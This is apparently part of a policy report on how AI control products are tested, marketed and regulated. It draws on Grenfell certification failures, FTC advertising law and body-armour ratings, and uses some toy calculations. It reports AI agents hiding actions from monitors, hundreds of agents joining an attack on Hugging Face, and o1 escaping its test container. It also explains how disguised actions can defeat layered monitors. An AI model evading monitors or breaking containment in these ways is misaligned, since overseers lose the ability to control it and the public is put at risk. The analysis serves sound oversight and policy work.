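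A large fire test of a complete wall was one way to show that combustible insulation was acceptable on a building over 18 metres tall. The result applied only to the combination of materials tested. Kingspan, an insulation manufacturer, tested a wall containing its K15 boards in 2005, then marketed K15 as suitable for tall buildings in general. It kept relying on the test after changing the product's composition. The inquiry concluded that Kingspan had knowingly created a false market.

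Celotex, a competitor, made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower. The wall Celotex tested in 2014 passed with the help of fire-resistant boards that the company's marketing did not mention.

Certificates helped spread these claims. The inquiry criticised the British Board of Agrément, a commercial certifier, and Local Authority Building Control, which represents councils' building inspectors, for issuing misleading certificates without enough scrutiny. Building professionals and inspectors relied on such certificates to judge whether materials were suitable.

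Several of these failures could easily happen with AI control products. A vendor might test a guardrail with one model, a few tools and strict permissions, then sell it for use with any agent, which would be like testing insulation in one wall and selling it for every wall. It might also change the model inside its monitor and keep quoting the old test result, as Kingspan did after changing K15. An official who saw only the certificate would have no reason to suspect either problem.

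Other parts of the comparison don't carry over. The inquiry found deliberate dishonesty by the manufacturers, and no comparable finding exists against the AI vendors and assessors discussed here. The building industry also had an agreed fire test that its members misused, whereas AI assessors still lack an agreed standard for a rigorous audit. A vendor can update faulty software on thousands of computers in a day, while replacing cladding can take years. Unlike a fire, though, a capable agent might look for a flaw in its sandbox, so AI officials who rely on a narrow test could be making a bigger mistake than the building inspectors did.

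### When assurance leads to more scrutiny

Outside assessors can also find problems that officials would never have known about. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review at OpenAI by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards.

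California's actions are also evidence that audits don't make officials passive. Nine days after signing the two audit laws, Newsom ordered the state to implement them faster. He also asked for recommendations on placing state-approved auditors inside frontier developers, having them verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a government-verified kill switch. Verifying the kill switch would put at least one kind of AI control product directly under state scrutiny.

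California sued OpenAI in November, the same week that the company announced its four assessors. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The new assessments did not dissuade him from suing. But the lawsuit followed a very public failure, so it is weak evidence of how closely officials would examine a company with a favourable audit and no known incidents.

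An assessment's value to regulators also depends on how much of it they see. OpenAI received a 61-page report from METR and Redwood, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose anything it removed. The researchers also had not verified OpenAI's repairs, so an official who concluded from the summary that the problems were solved would be relying on OpenAI's word.

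## Are products with a limited range still worth selling?

A control product that stops most of the harm from today's AI agents can be worth buying even if a stronger model will one day defeat it. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether selling such products also helps the world prepare for stronger models. Whether a product is worth selling also depends on the buyer, because a frontier developer can test a vendor's claim and a small business usually can't.

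### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues in *The case for AGI safety products* for businesses whose products make a profit and also make AGI (artificial general intelligence) meaningfully safer. He defines AGI as systems that can competently run research projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He says his arguments are less clear for superintelligence.

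Hobbhahn's main argument is that market feedback improves safety tools. Customers who use agents for real work run into failures that researchers might not have imagined, and a vendor can improve its product much faster when it can learn from many such cases. He compares AI safety to solar power, which needed scientific insights from universities before it needed companies that could manufacture at scale. He also thinks investors may provide money faster than donors. He expected that by 2026 or 2027 it would be possible to spend $10 million to $100 million on computing power for automated safety work.

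Tests by Apollo Research give some support to the claim about real work. Apollo inserted failures into records of real coding sessions and found the sessions more complex than the usual laboratory settings, which gives an attacker more room for strategy. But the records came from Apollo's own staff and a separate dataset, so the tests are evidence for using realistic data rather than for selling a product.

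Customers also notice delays, bills and blocked harmless work, but they may never discover a disguised action that the monitor let through. Their complaints therefore push a vendor to interrupt them less. Apollo already sells a cheaper "Lite" version of its monitor that catches 88.4% of high-severity failures instead of 92.9%. Apollo calls the catch rate slightly lower, but the share missed rises by more than 60%, from 7.1% to 11.6%. That may be a sensible trade for some customers, but Apollo will learn little about the extra misses from customers who never notice them.

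### What has to transfer

Hobbhahn calls it a "very load-bearing assumption" that work on present systems will help with future ones. He expects AGI to be a scaled-up version of current models, with breakthroughs in memory and learning that don't change the basic design. He also expects that some of the problems customers pay to solve will resemble the most dangerous ones. For example, access controls that stop a dishonest employee can also stop a misaligned model. He thinks agents will probably keep acting through code and other readable channels for some time, so a monitor will still have something to check even if nobody can read a model's reasoning.

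These are good reasons to expect designs and skills to transfer, but not to expect measured failure rates to transfer. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that tests of the models themselves are now Apollo's second priority in its research on scheming (models secretly working against people), because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". If a monitor's miss rate depends on what those models do, a vendor has to measure it again even if Hobbhahn is right about transfer.

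Cooperation between agents shows that a product's limited range can start to matter within months. In January 2026, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s product vision* (2026) set out a plan to secure single agents first, then teams and finally whole companies of agents, and said that AI systems were not yet at the level of such teams. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo had correctly predicted the kind of problem, which counts in favour of Hobbhahn's argument. But its monitor's catch rate comes from tests on individual tool calls, which are weak evidence that the monitor would recognise a plan spread across hundreds of agents.

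If the assumption fails, Hobbhahn accepts that turning research into products is "more distracting than helpful". Researchers would spend their time on tools for current software while the harder problem went unsolved. Profits would also make it hard to stop, because a vendor can almost always argue that a profitable detour will pay for safety work later. To guard against this, Apollo Research (2026) prioritizes companies at the frontier and has reserved a board seat for a director who is independent of the company and its investors and is allowed to put the company's mission first. It will add a second such seat if the board grows to six.

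Customers would lose much less, because a monitor that stops a coding agent from deleting a database is useful whether or not its design would work on AGI. The vendor could still sell that protection, but could no longer claim that buying it helps make future AI safe.

One reader of Hobbhahn's post worried that monitors might simply lead businesses to use more AI. Someone, apparently Hobbhahn, replied agreeing that good monitors would make commercial uses more capable, but expected little effect on the most advanced models. That doesn't fully answer the worry because, under the break-even rule, extra use can cancel a product's benefit even if the models stay the same.

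### Superhuman systems and the time before them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much more pessimistic. Its memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* collects statements and incidents to show how poorly developers control their models. It quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote for OpenAI in 2023 that nobody had a way to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI. They explained that existing training methods relied on human supervision, and that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. MIRI adds that developers create their models through automated training, so they don't understand them well and can only patch problems by trial and error.

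One of MIRI's cases directly concerns containment. In a hacking test of OpenAI's model o1, a server that the model was meant to break into failed to start. The model searched its surroundings, found a way into the program that hosted the test, and used that program to get the answer.

Most of MIRI's other cases show that developers can't reliably make a model behave as they intend. These cases are weaker evidence about controls outside the model, because an offline backup stays safe even if the model misbehaves. MIRI doesn't discuss control products. RAND's researchers hope that some physical safeguards could work even against a superintelligence, but no vendor has tested its product on one, so none has the evidence to claim that its product protects against one.

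Others think controls can be useful for a limited period. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* says its approach "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs". Redwood argues that it could work for some of the first AIs able to reduce the risk from later ones, for example by greatly speeding up safety research. Korbak reached a similar conclusion in *AI Control Safety Cases*, a talk he gave while working at AISI. He thought controls might not scale to superintelligence because human testers could not discover every strategy it might use.

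Redwood's aim during this period is to catch a scheming AI before it causes a catastrophe, which is easier than stopping every attempt forever. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attempts and every attempt it misses causes a catastrophe. If the developer shuts the model down after the first alarm, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. If the developer keeps using the model through 20 independent attempts, the chance rises to 88%. The plan therefore depends heavily on what staff do after an alarm. OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the alarm in June 2026.

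*The Case Against AI Control Research* accepts that these methods aren't meant for much more powerful AI, but considers this a reason to work on something else. It argues that deliberate scheming by early systems accounts for only a small part of the risk of human extinction, and that superintelligence is extremely dangerous unless people solve some technical problems before building it. A comment in *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?* suggests that controls could still help if developers also delay for as long as they can and work on whatever might get them beyond this stage. On that view, a control is much less useful if the developer spends the extra time only on building a stronger model.

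These positions imply different limits on an honest sales pitch:

| View | What a vendor could honestly say | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Work on present systems transfers | "We expect this design to help with future agents" | "Our test results will hold for future agents" |
| Controls are useful for a limited period | "This can help you catch dangerous behaviour if you retest it and act on its alarms" | "This is a permanent solution" |
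| Current methods cannot secure a superintelligence | "This reduces the damage today's agents do" | "This makes it safe to build a superintelligence" |

A vendor selling a monitor for today's coding agents could make much the same claim under all three. The disagreement matters more when the vendor says its product prepares customers for future agents.

### Do imperfect layers add up?

A common answer to doubts about a single control is to use several. Two layers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will both miss only 1% if their failures are independent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail one time in ten billion. If the layers always fail in the same conditions, the chance is still 10%, so nine of the layers add no protection.

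A capable AI system can make failures overlap. Suppose a share h of its dangerous actions is disguised well enough to defeat every layer, and each of two layers independently misses a share r of the rest. Then

*share missed by both = h + (1 − h) × r²*

If h is 4% and r is 6.25%, each layer alone misses 10%. Together they miss 4.4%, more than four times the 1% a buyer would expect if the layers were independent. Adding more layers of the same kind cannot bring the total below 4%. If a stronger agent raises h to 40%, the two layers together miss about 40%.

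Layers that use similar AI models may well overlap in this way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence from many pairs of models that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. By default, Apollo's monitor uses one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and works without extra setup on those companies' coding agents. Using two developers' models may reduce the overlap, but the published catch rate doesn't show by how much.

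Layers can also depend on the same evidence. *AI 185 preference cascade*, a commentary from September 2026, describes OpenAI as extremely dependent on reading its models' reasoning and other developers as quite dependent on it. If a company's three monitors all read this reasoning, a model that stops revealing its plans there could weaken all three.

In some products with several stages, a dangerous action gets through if any one stage misses it. Apollo's monitor works this way because its more expensive model sees only the actions that the cheaper one escalates. If two such stages each independently missed 10% of dangerous actions, the product would miss 19%, compared with 1% if either stage could catch an action on its own. Apollo reduces this problem by choosing a cheap model that tends to escalate too much. The design saves money, but a buyer shouldn't count the two stages as two layers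 of protection.

Controls that fail for different reasons are more valuable. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems safe, mostly through training, against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three methods that are cheap and easy to add to current training shared almost all their weaknesses, including vulnerability to sudden jumps in capability. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It doesn't cover monitoring, which they consider a promising addition because it is so different from the methods they studied.

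Some products with a limited range are still worth selling because they catch dangerous actions that other controls miss. Suppose a company already has a control that misses 10% of dangerous actions. Adding a second control that misses 40%, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the total missed to 4%. The company should choose it over a control with a better test score that misses the same 10% as the first, because that control would add nothing.

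Separate test reports can't show which of these situations a buyer is in. The buyer would have to run the same planted failures through both controls and count how many get past both. With 200 planted failures and two controls that each miss 10%, about two would get past both if the misses were independent, and 20 if they overlapped completely. The buyer should repeat the test after upgrading the agent, since the overlap may have grown.

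### What frontier developers buy

Public evidence suggests that frontier developers mostly build their own controls and pay outsiders to attack them. Anthropic did this with auto mode, and in September 2026 OpenAI ran a similar pilot in which Apollo Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitor for coding agents. When Apollo described the work in October, it was still helping to fix the vulnerabilities it had found.

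Irregular does similar work. According to its *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, OpenAI cited Irregular's tests in the system cards for several models, and Google DeepMind researchers used Irregular's platform for a paper on AI cyberattacks. Irregular also designs defences, among which it lists a white paper with Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, a testing company, and said that more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools.

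Developers don't publish complete lists of what they buy, so they may use more purchased guardrails and monitors than this suggests. But a small business should be careful when a vendor names a frontier developer as a customer. The developer may have hired the vendor to find weaknesses and never relied on the product the vendor is now selling.

Skilled buyers can also fail to use their skills. Anthropic, for example, didn't check whether Irregular's test machines were online. Good tests are becoming harder to build, too. Executives told CTech that companies once gave models "first-grade-level tests" and now need "university-level simulations".

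Smaller businesses are easier to mislead than frontier developers. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* tells customers that "Dangerous actions are blocked before they run". Apollo's more technical announcement gives the catch rate, describes the test data and explains the choice of models. A frontier developer could read those details and repeat the test on its own agents, but a five-person company that installs the free version may only read the sales page.

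OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents. This could help small companies by giving them security tests they might never have run themselves. But OpenAI would then supply both the platform and the tests of the agents on it, and an inexperienced customer would be unlikely to notice if the tests left something out. OpenAI says it will keep developing Promptfoo's open-source tool, which gives customers with enough expertise another way to check.

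Officials also often depend on what companies tell them. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that agents do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked companies and the government to publish more about how well safeguards work, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

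Hobbhahn testified at the same hearing. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he warned that capabilities were outpacing alignment, the work of making models' aims match their developers'. According to Apollo's summary of his testimony, tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. This is a frank thing for the head of a monitoring company to tell lawmakers, and customers would benefit from seeing it next to the catch rate.

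### The cost of too much caution

A vendor that explains its product's limits may lose sales to a competitor that doesn't. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but some vendors can't easily afford to lose customers. Pau and Muppidi reported in *For Startups Safeguarding AI Models, Revenue Remains Modest* that corporate buyers had been slow to pay for products that protect AI models. Apollo acknowledges that buyers struggle to judge what its monitor is worth because the damage it prevents is hard to price.

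Lost sales can also leave companies without useful protection. Suppose 100 companies have agents that would each take 20 harmful actions a year, and a product stops 90% of those actions. A frank vendor persuades 60 companies to buy it, while a vendor that exaggerates persuades 80.

| Share of harmful actions the product stops | Total harm with the frank vendor | Total harm with the exaggerating vendor | Growth in risky work at which the exaggeration does more harm than good |
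|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 920 | 560 | More than 3.25-fold |
| 50%, after all the companies upgrade their agents | 1,400 | 1,200 | More than 1.25-fold |

If customers don't change how they use their agents, as the totals assume, exaggeration prevents 360 harmful actions a year before the upgrade and 200 afterwards, only because more companies buy the product. The last column shows how much extra risky work the exaggerating vendor's customers could give their agents before this advantage disappeared. After the upgrade, an increase of just over 25% would be enough to eliminate it. The table also doesn't account for the frank vendor's customers having more reason to retest the product.

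A vendor can be frank about its product's limits without making the product sound useless. It could admit that its monitor missed 7% of severe failures in a test and point out that, with no monitor, all of them would have gone through. An official who banned every control that might fail against a future model would leave businesses with less protection from the agents they already use. But a vendor that voluntarily admits its product's limits still risks losing customers to one that doesn't. That risk would be much smaller if all vendors had to publish the same facts.

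## What does the law already require of safety claims?

In the United States, a vendor must have evidence for a safety claim before making it. This rule covers what an advertisement implies as well as what it states, so it forbids many overclaims. But it doesn't require the vendor to publish the evidence or to repeat the test when a stronger model is released. Newer AI laws in the European Union and California set more detailed rules for particular statements, but cover few control products.

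### The reasonable-basis rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. According to an outline published by NYIPLA, an association of intellectual-property lawyers in New York, an advertisement is deceptive if it misrepresents or omits information in a way that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. The information must matter to their decision to buy or use the product, but the FTC need not prove that anyone suffered harm. Because the test includes omissions, a vendor can break the law by failing to disclose that it used weak models in its tests.

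A policy statement from the FTC (1984) adds that a company needs a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before publishing it. Without one, the company has broken the law even if the claim later proves true. How much evidence the FTC expects depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting evidence and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. For a sandbox, these factors mostly favour a high standard, since an escape could be very damaging and testing against a current model is usually cheap by comparison.

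The standard also rises when an advertisement mentions evidence, because a company that writes "tests prove" must have at least the level of proof it advertises. The law firm Kelley Drye's guide, *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, advises companies to design their tests around the specific claim and to use a 95% confidence level. It also says that a typical customer should be able to expect the promised result under normal conditions. If most customers run their agents on a newer model than the one tested, the test did not reproduce normal conditions.

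Lawyers sometimes use surveys to find out what an advertisement implies. According to guidance from ANA, the American advertisers' association, an advertiser must generally be able to support any claim that more than 20% of consumers take from an advertisement. Vendors have some protection because the FTC commits to challenging advertisements only on reasonable interpretations of them. It would probably be unreasonable to read "blocks prompt injection" as a promise to contain a superintelligence.

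The FTC warns in its statement that approval from an industry's self-regulation group is not automatically a defence for a company, and the agency would have little reason to defer more to a private certificate such as AIUC-1.

### A "100%" claim, step by step

An invented vendor advertises: "Tests prove that our sandbox stops 100% of escapes." Its evidence is a test in which an agent running on last year's model tried to escape 600 times and never succeeded. Most of the vendor's customers now use a much stronger model. The rule applies as follows:

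1. *What does the advertisement claim?* It states that the sandbox stops every escape and that tests prove this. Because it sets no limit, it also implies that the sandbox works with the models customers use today. If 90 of 200 surveyed buyers understood it that way, the share would be 45%, far above 20%.
2. *Is the claim objective?* Anyone can count escapes, so it is. A slogan such as "peace of mind" might not be.
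3. *Does the evidence match the claim?* Zero escapes in 600 independent attempts is compatible with a true escape rate of up to 0.5%, at 95% confidence. Even for last year's model, the test therefore supports "at least 99.5% of attempts like these" better than it supports "100%". It contains no attempts by the stronger model at all.
4. *Could other evidence fill the gap?* Perhaps for a narrower claim. If the sandbox has no network hardware, an engineer can explain why no model could use a network connection from inside it. That argument would not cover an agent that took over the host machine, so it can't support a claim about all escapes, and it is not a test.
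5. *Does the claim matter to buyers?* Almost certainly, since stopping escapes is what they are paying for.
6. *Can the vendor repair the problem later?* Only in part. If it ran the test again with the stronger model and nothing escaped, the FTC might drop the case or seek a narrower order, but the vendor would still have published the claim without a basis. If 30 attempts succeeded, the FTC could also allege that the claim was false, and for that charge it doesn't matter when anyone collected the evidence.

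The vendor could lawfully advertise the same test by writing that its sandbox stopped all 600 attempts by an agent using last year's model, and stating just as prominently that it had not tested newer models. The rule therefore penalizes the vendor's wording and does not require every product to work against every model.

### Three cases about tested performance

The FTC has applied this rule to several technology companies whose products did less than advertised. None of the three cases below concerns an AI control product, but each company sold an automated tool that was supposed to detect or fix something for the customer.

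| Product | What the company claimed | What the FTC alleged | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv Express, a weapons scanner | It detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | It missed weapons, including a 7-inch knife used in a school stabbing, and raised many false alarms | Some schools could cancel their contracts, and Evolv may not misstate the scanner's performance |
| Workado's AI Content Detector | It identifies AI-written text with 98% accuracy | In independent tests on general-purpose text, its accuracy was 53% | Workado must have reliable evidence for such claims and had to notify customers |
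| accessiBe's accessWidget | It makes any website meet the main guidelines on access for disabled people | It failed on basic features such as menus, headings and tables | accessiBe paid $1 million and may not repeat the claim without evidence |

Evolv's claim most resembles a promise to stop every escape. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that the company also advertised 70% lower staffing costs and better accuracy than ordinary metal detectors. This gave schools a reason to replace guards and older machines, just as a developer might replace its own checks with a purchased monitor. According to the FTC, the 2024 settlement, which the commissioners approved 5-0, forbids Evolv to misrepresent "testing, or the results of any testing". Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, described the first charge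 as one of "false and unsubstantiated claims" about effectiveness. He now chairs the agency, so the approach has continued under new leadership.

Workado is a better example of a result stretched beyond its validated range. The FTC alleged in 2025 that Workado had trained or adjusted its detector only for academic writing, while telling customers that it had used a wide range of material, including blog posts. On general text, 53% accuracy is barely better than chance if half the samples come from people. In the notation used earlier, Workado advertised a low e and widened the setting, S, without telling customers. A guardrail vendor that tests on one model and advertises for all models widens C instead, and the FTC's reasoning applies equally to both cases.

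The accessiBe order, also from 2025, bars the company from claiming without evidence that its tool keeps a website compliant as the site's content changes. A vendor that promises lasting protection while customers keep upgrading their agents makes a similar claim, and would need evidence that the protection holds after upgrades.

All three cases ended in settlements, so no court weighed the evidence. The BBC reported that Evolv admitted no wrongdoing. A vendor could argue that a metal scanner is easier to judge than a monitor, because a scanner either finds a knife or misses it, while experts may disagree about whether an agent's action was dangerous. Such disagreement makes a case against a control vendor harder to prove, but it also gives the vendor a reason not to advertise a 100% success rate.

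### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for information, a spokesperson for the agency confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

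The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which relies on an unnamed source quoted by Axios. If so, the FTC can compare what the companies told customers about their safeguards with their own records. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reported that the agency also wanted to question Anthropic's executives. An article in the National Law Review suggests that the inquiry could test whether a developer acts deceptively when "its public assurances overstate the effectiveness of its safeguards", and adds that the FTC needs no new AI law to examine this.

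Nine states had also sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws by mid-October. Florida sued first, in June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed in October, each in its own state court, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. These suits mostly concern ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults. They allege that OpenAI misled people about the chatbot's safety, not about containing an agent. Arkansas's suit comes closest to that subject, because it seeks to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has additional safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

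California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its assurances of control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. According to the complaint, these statements were misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its most advanced models. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices.

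OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published. Its point about other developers is fair when it comes to blame, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of deception, because a company that knows a problem is unsolved has more reason to be careful about calling its sandbox secure.

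The case may not settle how the law treats a safety claim based on an honest but outdated test. A court could ask which models OpenAI had used to test its sandbox, and whether "secure" implied protection against newer ones. But California makes a more serious allegation, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The state could win on that ground without the court deciding how long a test result remains valid.

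All these actions target companies that develop AI models, and none names a vendor of AI control products as a defendant. The FTC reportedly plans to send demands to outside organisations as well, and the National Law Review mentions researchers at METR, which doesn't sell control products. Vendors could still be under investigation, since inquiries into advertisers' evidence will rarely become public before they end, according to the FTC's 1984 statement. A vendor may even be an easier target than a developer, because its claims about a sandbox advertise the product it sells, whereas OpenAI described its sandbox to the public but did not sell it.

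### Duties in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires more disclosure for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which it tested the system, and describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Article 15 requires the same instructions to include the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. Once these duties apply, a business customer should receive much of the information that American advertising law lets a company withhold.

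A separate control product will usually fall outside the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include monitoring a coding agent or filtering a chatbot's prompts, and a kill switch that contains no AI is not an AI system under the Act. A monitor could be high-risk if it served as a safety component in, say, an electricity network, because the failure of such a component could endanger people. But the Act's introductory text excludes components that serve only cybersecurity purposes, and a vendor might well describe its monitor that way.

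The Act can still apply to some vendors indirectly. When a company builds someone else's tool into a high-risk system, Article 25 requires a written agreement in which the supplier promises the information and help the company needs to comply. A guardrail vendor whose filter became part of a hiring system might therefore have to share its test results with that system's provider. It would have no such duty to a software firm that used the same filter on a coding agent.

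California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. It defines frontier developers by the computing power they use to train a model. Large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

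SB 53 does not apply to a vendor that trains no frontier model, but it could apply to a developer that repeats the vendor's claim. If a large developer announced that a purchased monitor would catch any attempt at sabotage, the developer would be responsible for that statement, not the vendor that supplied the claim. The developer might escape liability by showing that it had reasonably trusted the vendor. That defence ought to be weaker for a company with the staff to repeat the vendor's test, though no court seems to have considered the question.

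### Where the law stops short

The largest gap is that American law requires a company to have evidence for its claims but not to show it to anyone except an investigator. MuleSoft's claim that its kill order works even on an evasive agent is specific enough for the rule to apply, so the company should have had evidence before making it, and may well have. But it didn't have to publish that evidence, so neither customers nor a competitor who tested more thoroughly and advertised more modestly can check it.

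Sales between expert businesses are another weak point. Selling to organisations doesn't exempt a vendor, since Evolv's customers included schools, hospitals and stadiums. But an advertisement's meaning depends on who is likely to read it. For example, a claim might be misread by 5% of a frontier developer's engineers and 40% of small-business owners. If the vendor sold only to frontier developers, the share misled would be well below the advertisers' 20% threshold. If the audience were 100 such engineers and 900 owners, the share would be 36.5%. The same claim can therefore be lawful in a technical meeting and deceptive on a public sales page. The FTC is also less likely to hear about claims made in a technical meeting.

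A safety claim that was true when the vendor made it can later become outdated. The reasonable-basis rule concerns the evidence a company held before it published an advertisement, and sets no date by which that evidence expires. If the advertisement stays online after a much stronger model comes out, the FTC could argue that the vendor is publishing it again each day without a basis. That argument is harder to make about a brochure the customer received a year earlier. When the customer upgrades the agent and the vendor says nothing, there may be no new claim to challenge, even though the old one no longer describes the customer's situation.

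A vendor's contract can disclaim much of what its advertising implies. Vendors of business software commonly supply it "as is", decline to promise that it will detect every threat, and cap their liability at the fees the customer has paid. They may add a clause under which the contract replaces everything the sales staff said. A customer that pays $60,000 a year for a monitor and loses $5 million when it fails would recover at most 1.2% of the loss under a cap of one year's fees. Such terms don't bind the FTC, which has long held that accurate small print may not cure a misleading headline. But customers can't sue under the FTC Act, and an FTC settlement may do little to compensate them. The settlement with Evolv, for example, let certain schools cancel their contracts.

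Enforcement is also slow compared with AI development. The FTC announced its case against Evolv in November 2024, and the schools that could cancel had signed their contracts between April 2022 and June 2023, at least 17 months earlier. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, the length of tasks that AI systems can do would grow about 19-fold in 17 months. By the time a similar case against a control vendor ended, the vendor's customers would probably have replaced the agents that the misleading claim was about.

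## Which disclosures would keep a claim within its tested range?

Vendors would find it harder to overclaim if they had to publish a range statement with six parts: the AI systems the product was tested against, the test setting, the tester's effort, the results, the uses the claim excludes, and the events after which the claim expires. Nobody appears to require all of this from vendors of AI control products, but AI auditors, body armour makers and the EU already use or propose parts of it.

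Disclosure has often failed to protect inexperienced buyers. A statement of the tested range would probably help most if insurers, large customers and other experts read it and acted on it.

### Ratings that name the threat

The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), a US government agency, sets the ratings for police body armour. NIJ (2023) links each rating to particular ammunition at a particular speed. For the lowest rating, HG1, testers fire a 9mm bullet at 398 metres per second and a .357 Magnum bullet at 436. For HG2 they use a faster 9mm bullet and a .44 Magnum. The ratings RF1 to RF3 cover rifles. An officer can therefore compare a vest's rating with the weapons he expects to face, which he could not do if the vest were labelled only "bulletproof".

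NIJ introduced these names partly to reduce confusion. Under the old system, Level IIIA covered handguns and Level III covered rifles, so a buyer could easily have thought that a IIIA vest was the stronger of the two and trusted it too much, even if nobody had made a false statement about it. Police Magazine complained that the old labels did not make clear that soft armour is certified only against handgun rounds.

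NIJ also keeps its list of threats in a separate document from its test methods, so it can change the ammunition without rewriting the standard for every vest, helmet and shield. The list is exact enough that NIJ has since corrected the weight of one rifle bullet by two grains, or about 0.13 grams. AI testers could keep a similar shared list of agents, each with a fixed model version, set of tools and computing budget, and vendors could cite the agents their products were tested against.

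The comparison has limits because an AI agent may look for gaps in its controls, while a bullet does not look for a gap in the vest. A bullet's danger also depends on a few measurable properties, whereas an agent may be poor at writing code but good at deceiving a monitor. AI threats also change much faster. The previous armour standard dates from 2008, according to Armor OS's *NIJ Threat Levels Explained*, a commercial guide, so it was 15 years old when NIJ replaced it. A list of AI agents would need new entries every few months.

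### Audits that state their own depth

A buyer also needs to know how hard the tester looked for failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The level describes how thorough the audit was, and therefore how much confidence its conclusion deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
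|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing one AI system from the outside | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between paperwork and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least, with partial access to the workings of several systems, internal records and staff | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
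| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to every model and authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with checks on the computing hardware and surprise inspections | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors rely largely on the company's statements about what they can't see. They can find obvious safeguard failures and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, which can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. An AAL-3 audit should reveal most corner-cutting and any large undisclosed training run. An AAL-4 audit is meant to detect determined cheating, and Brundage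 and colleagues think it might one day help to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 no earlier than 2027. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

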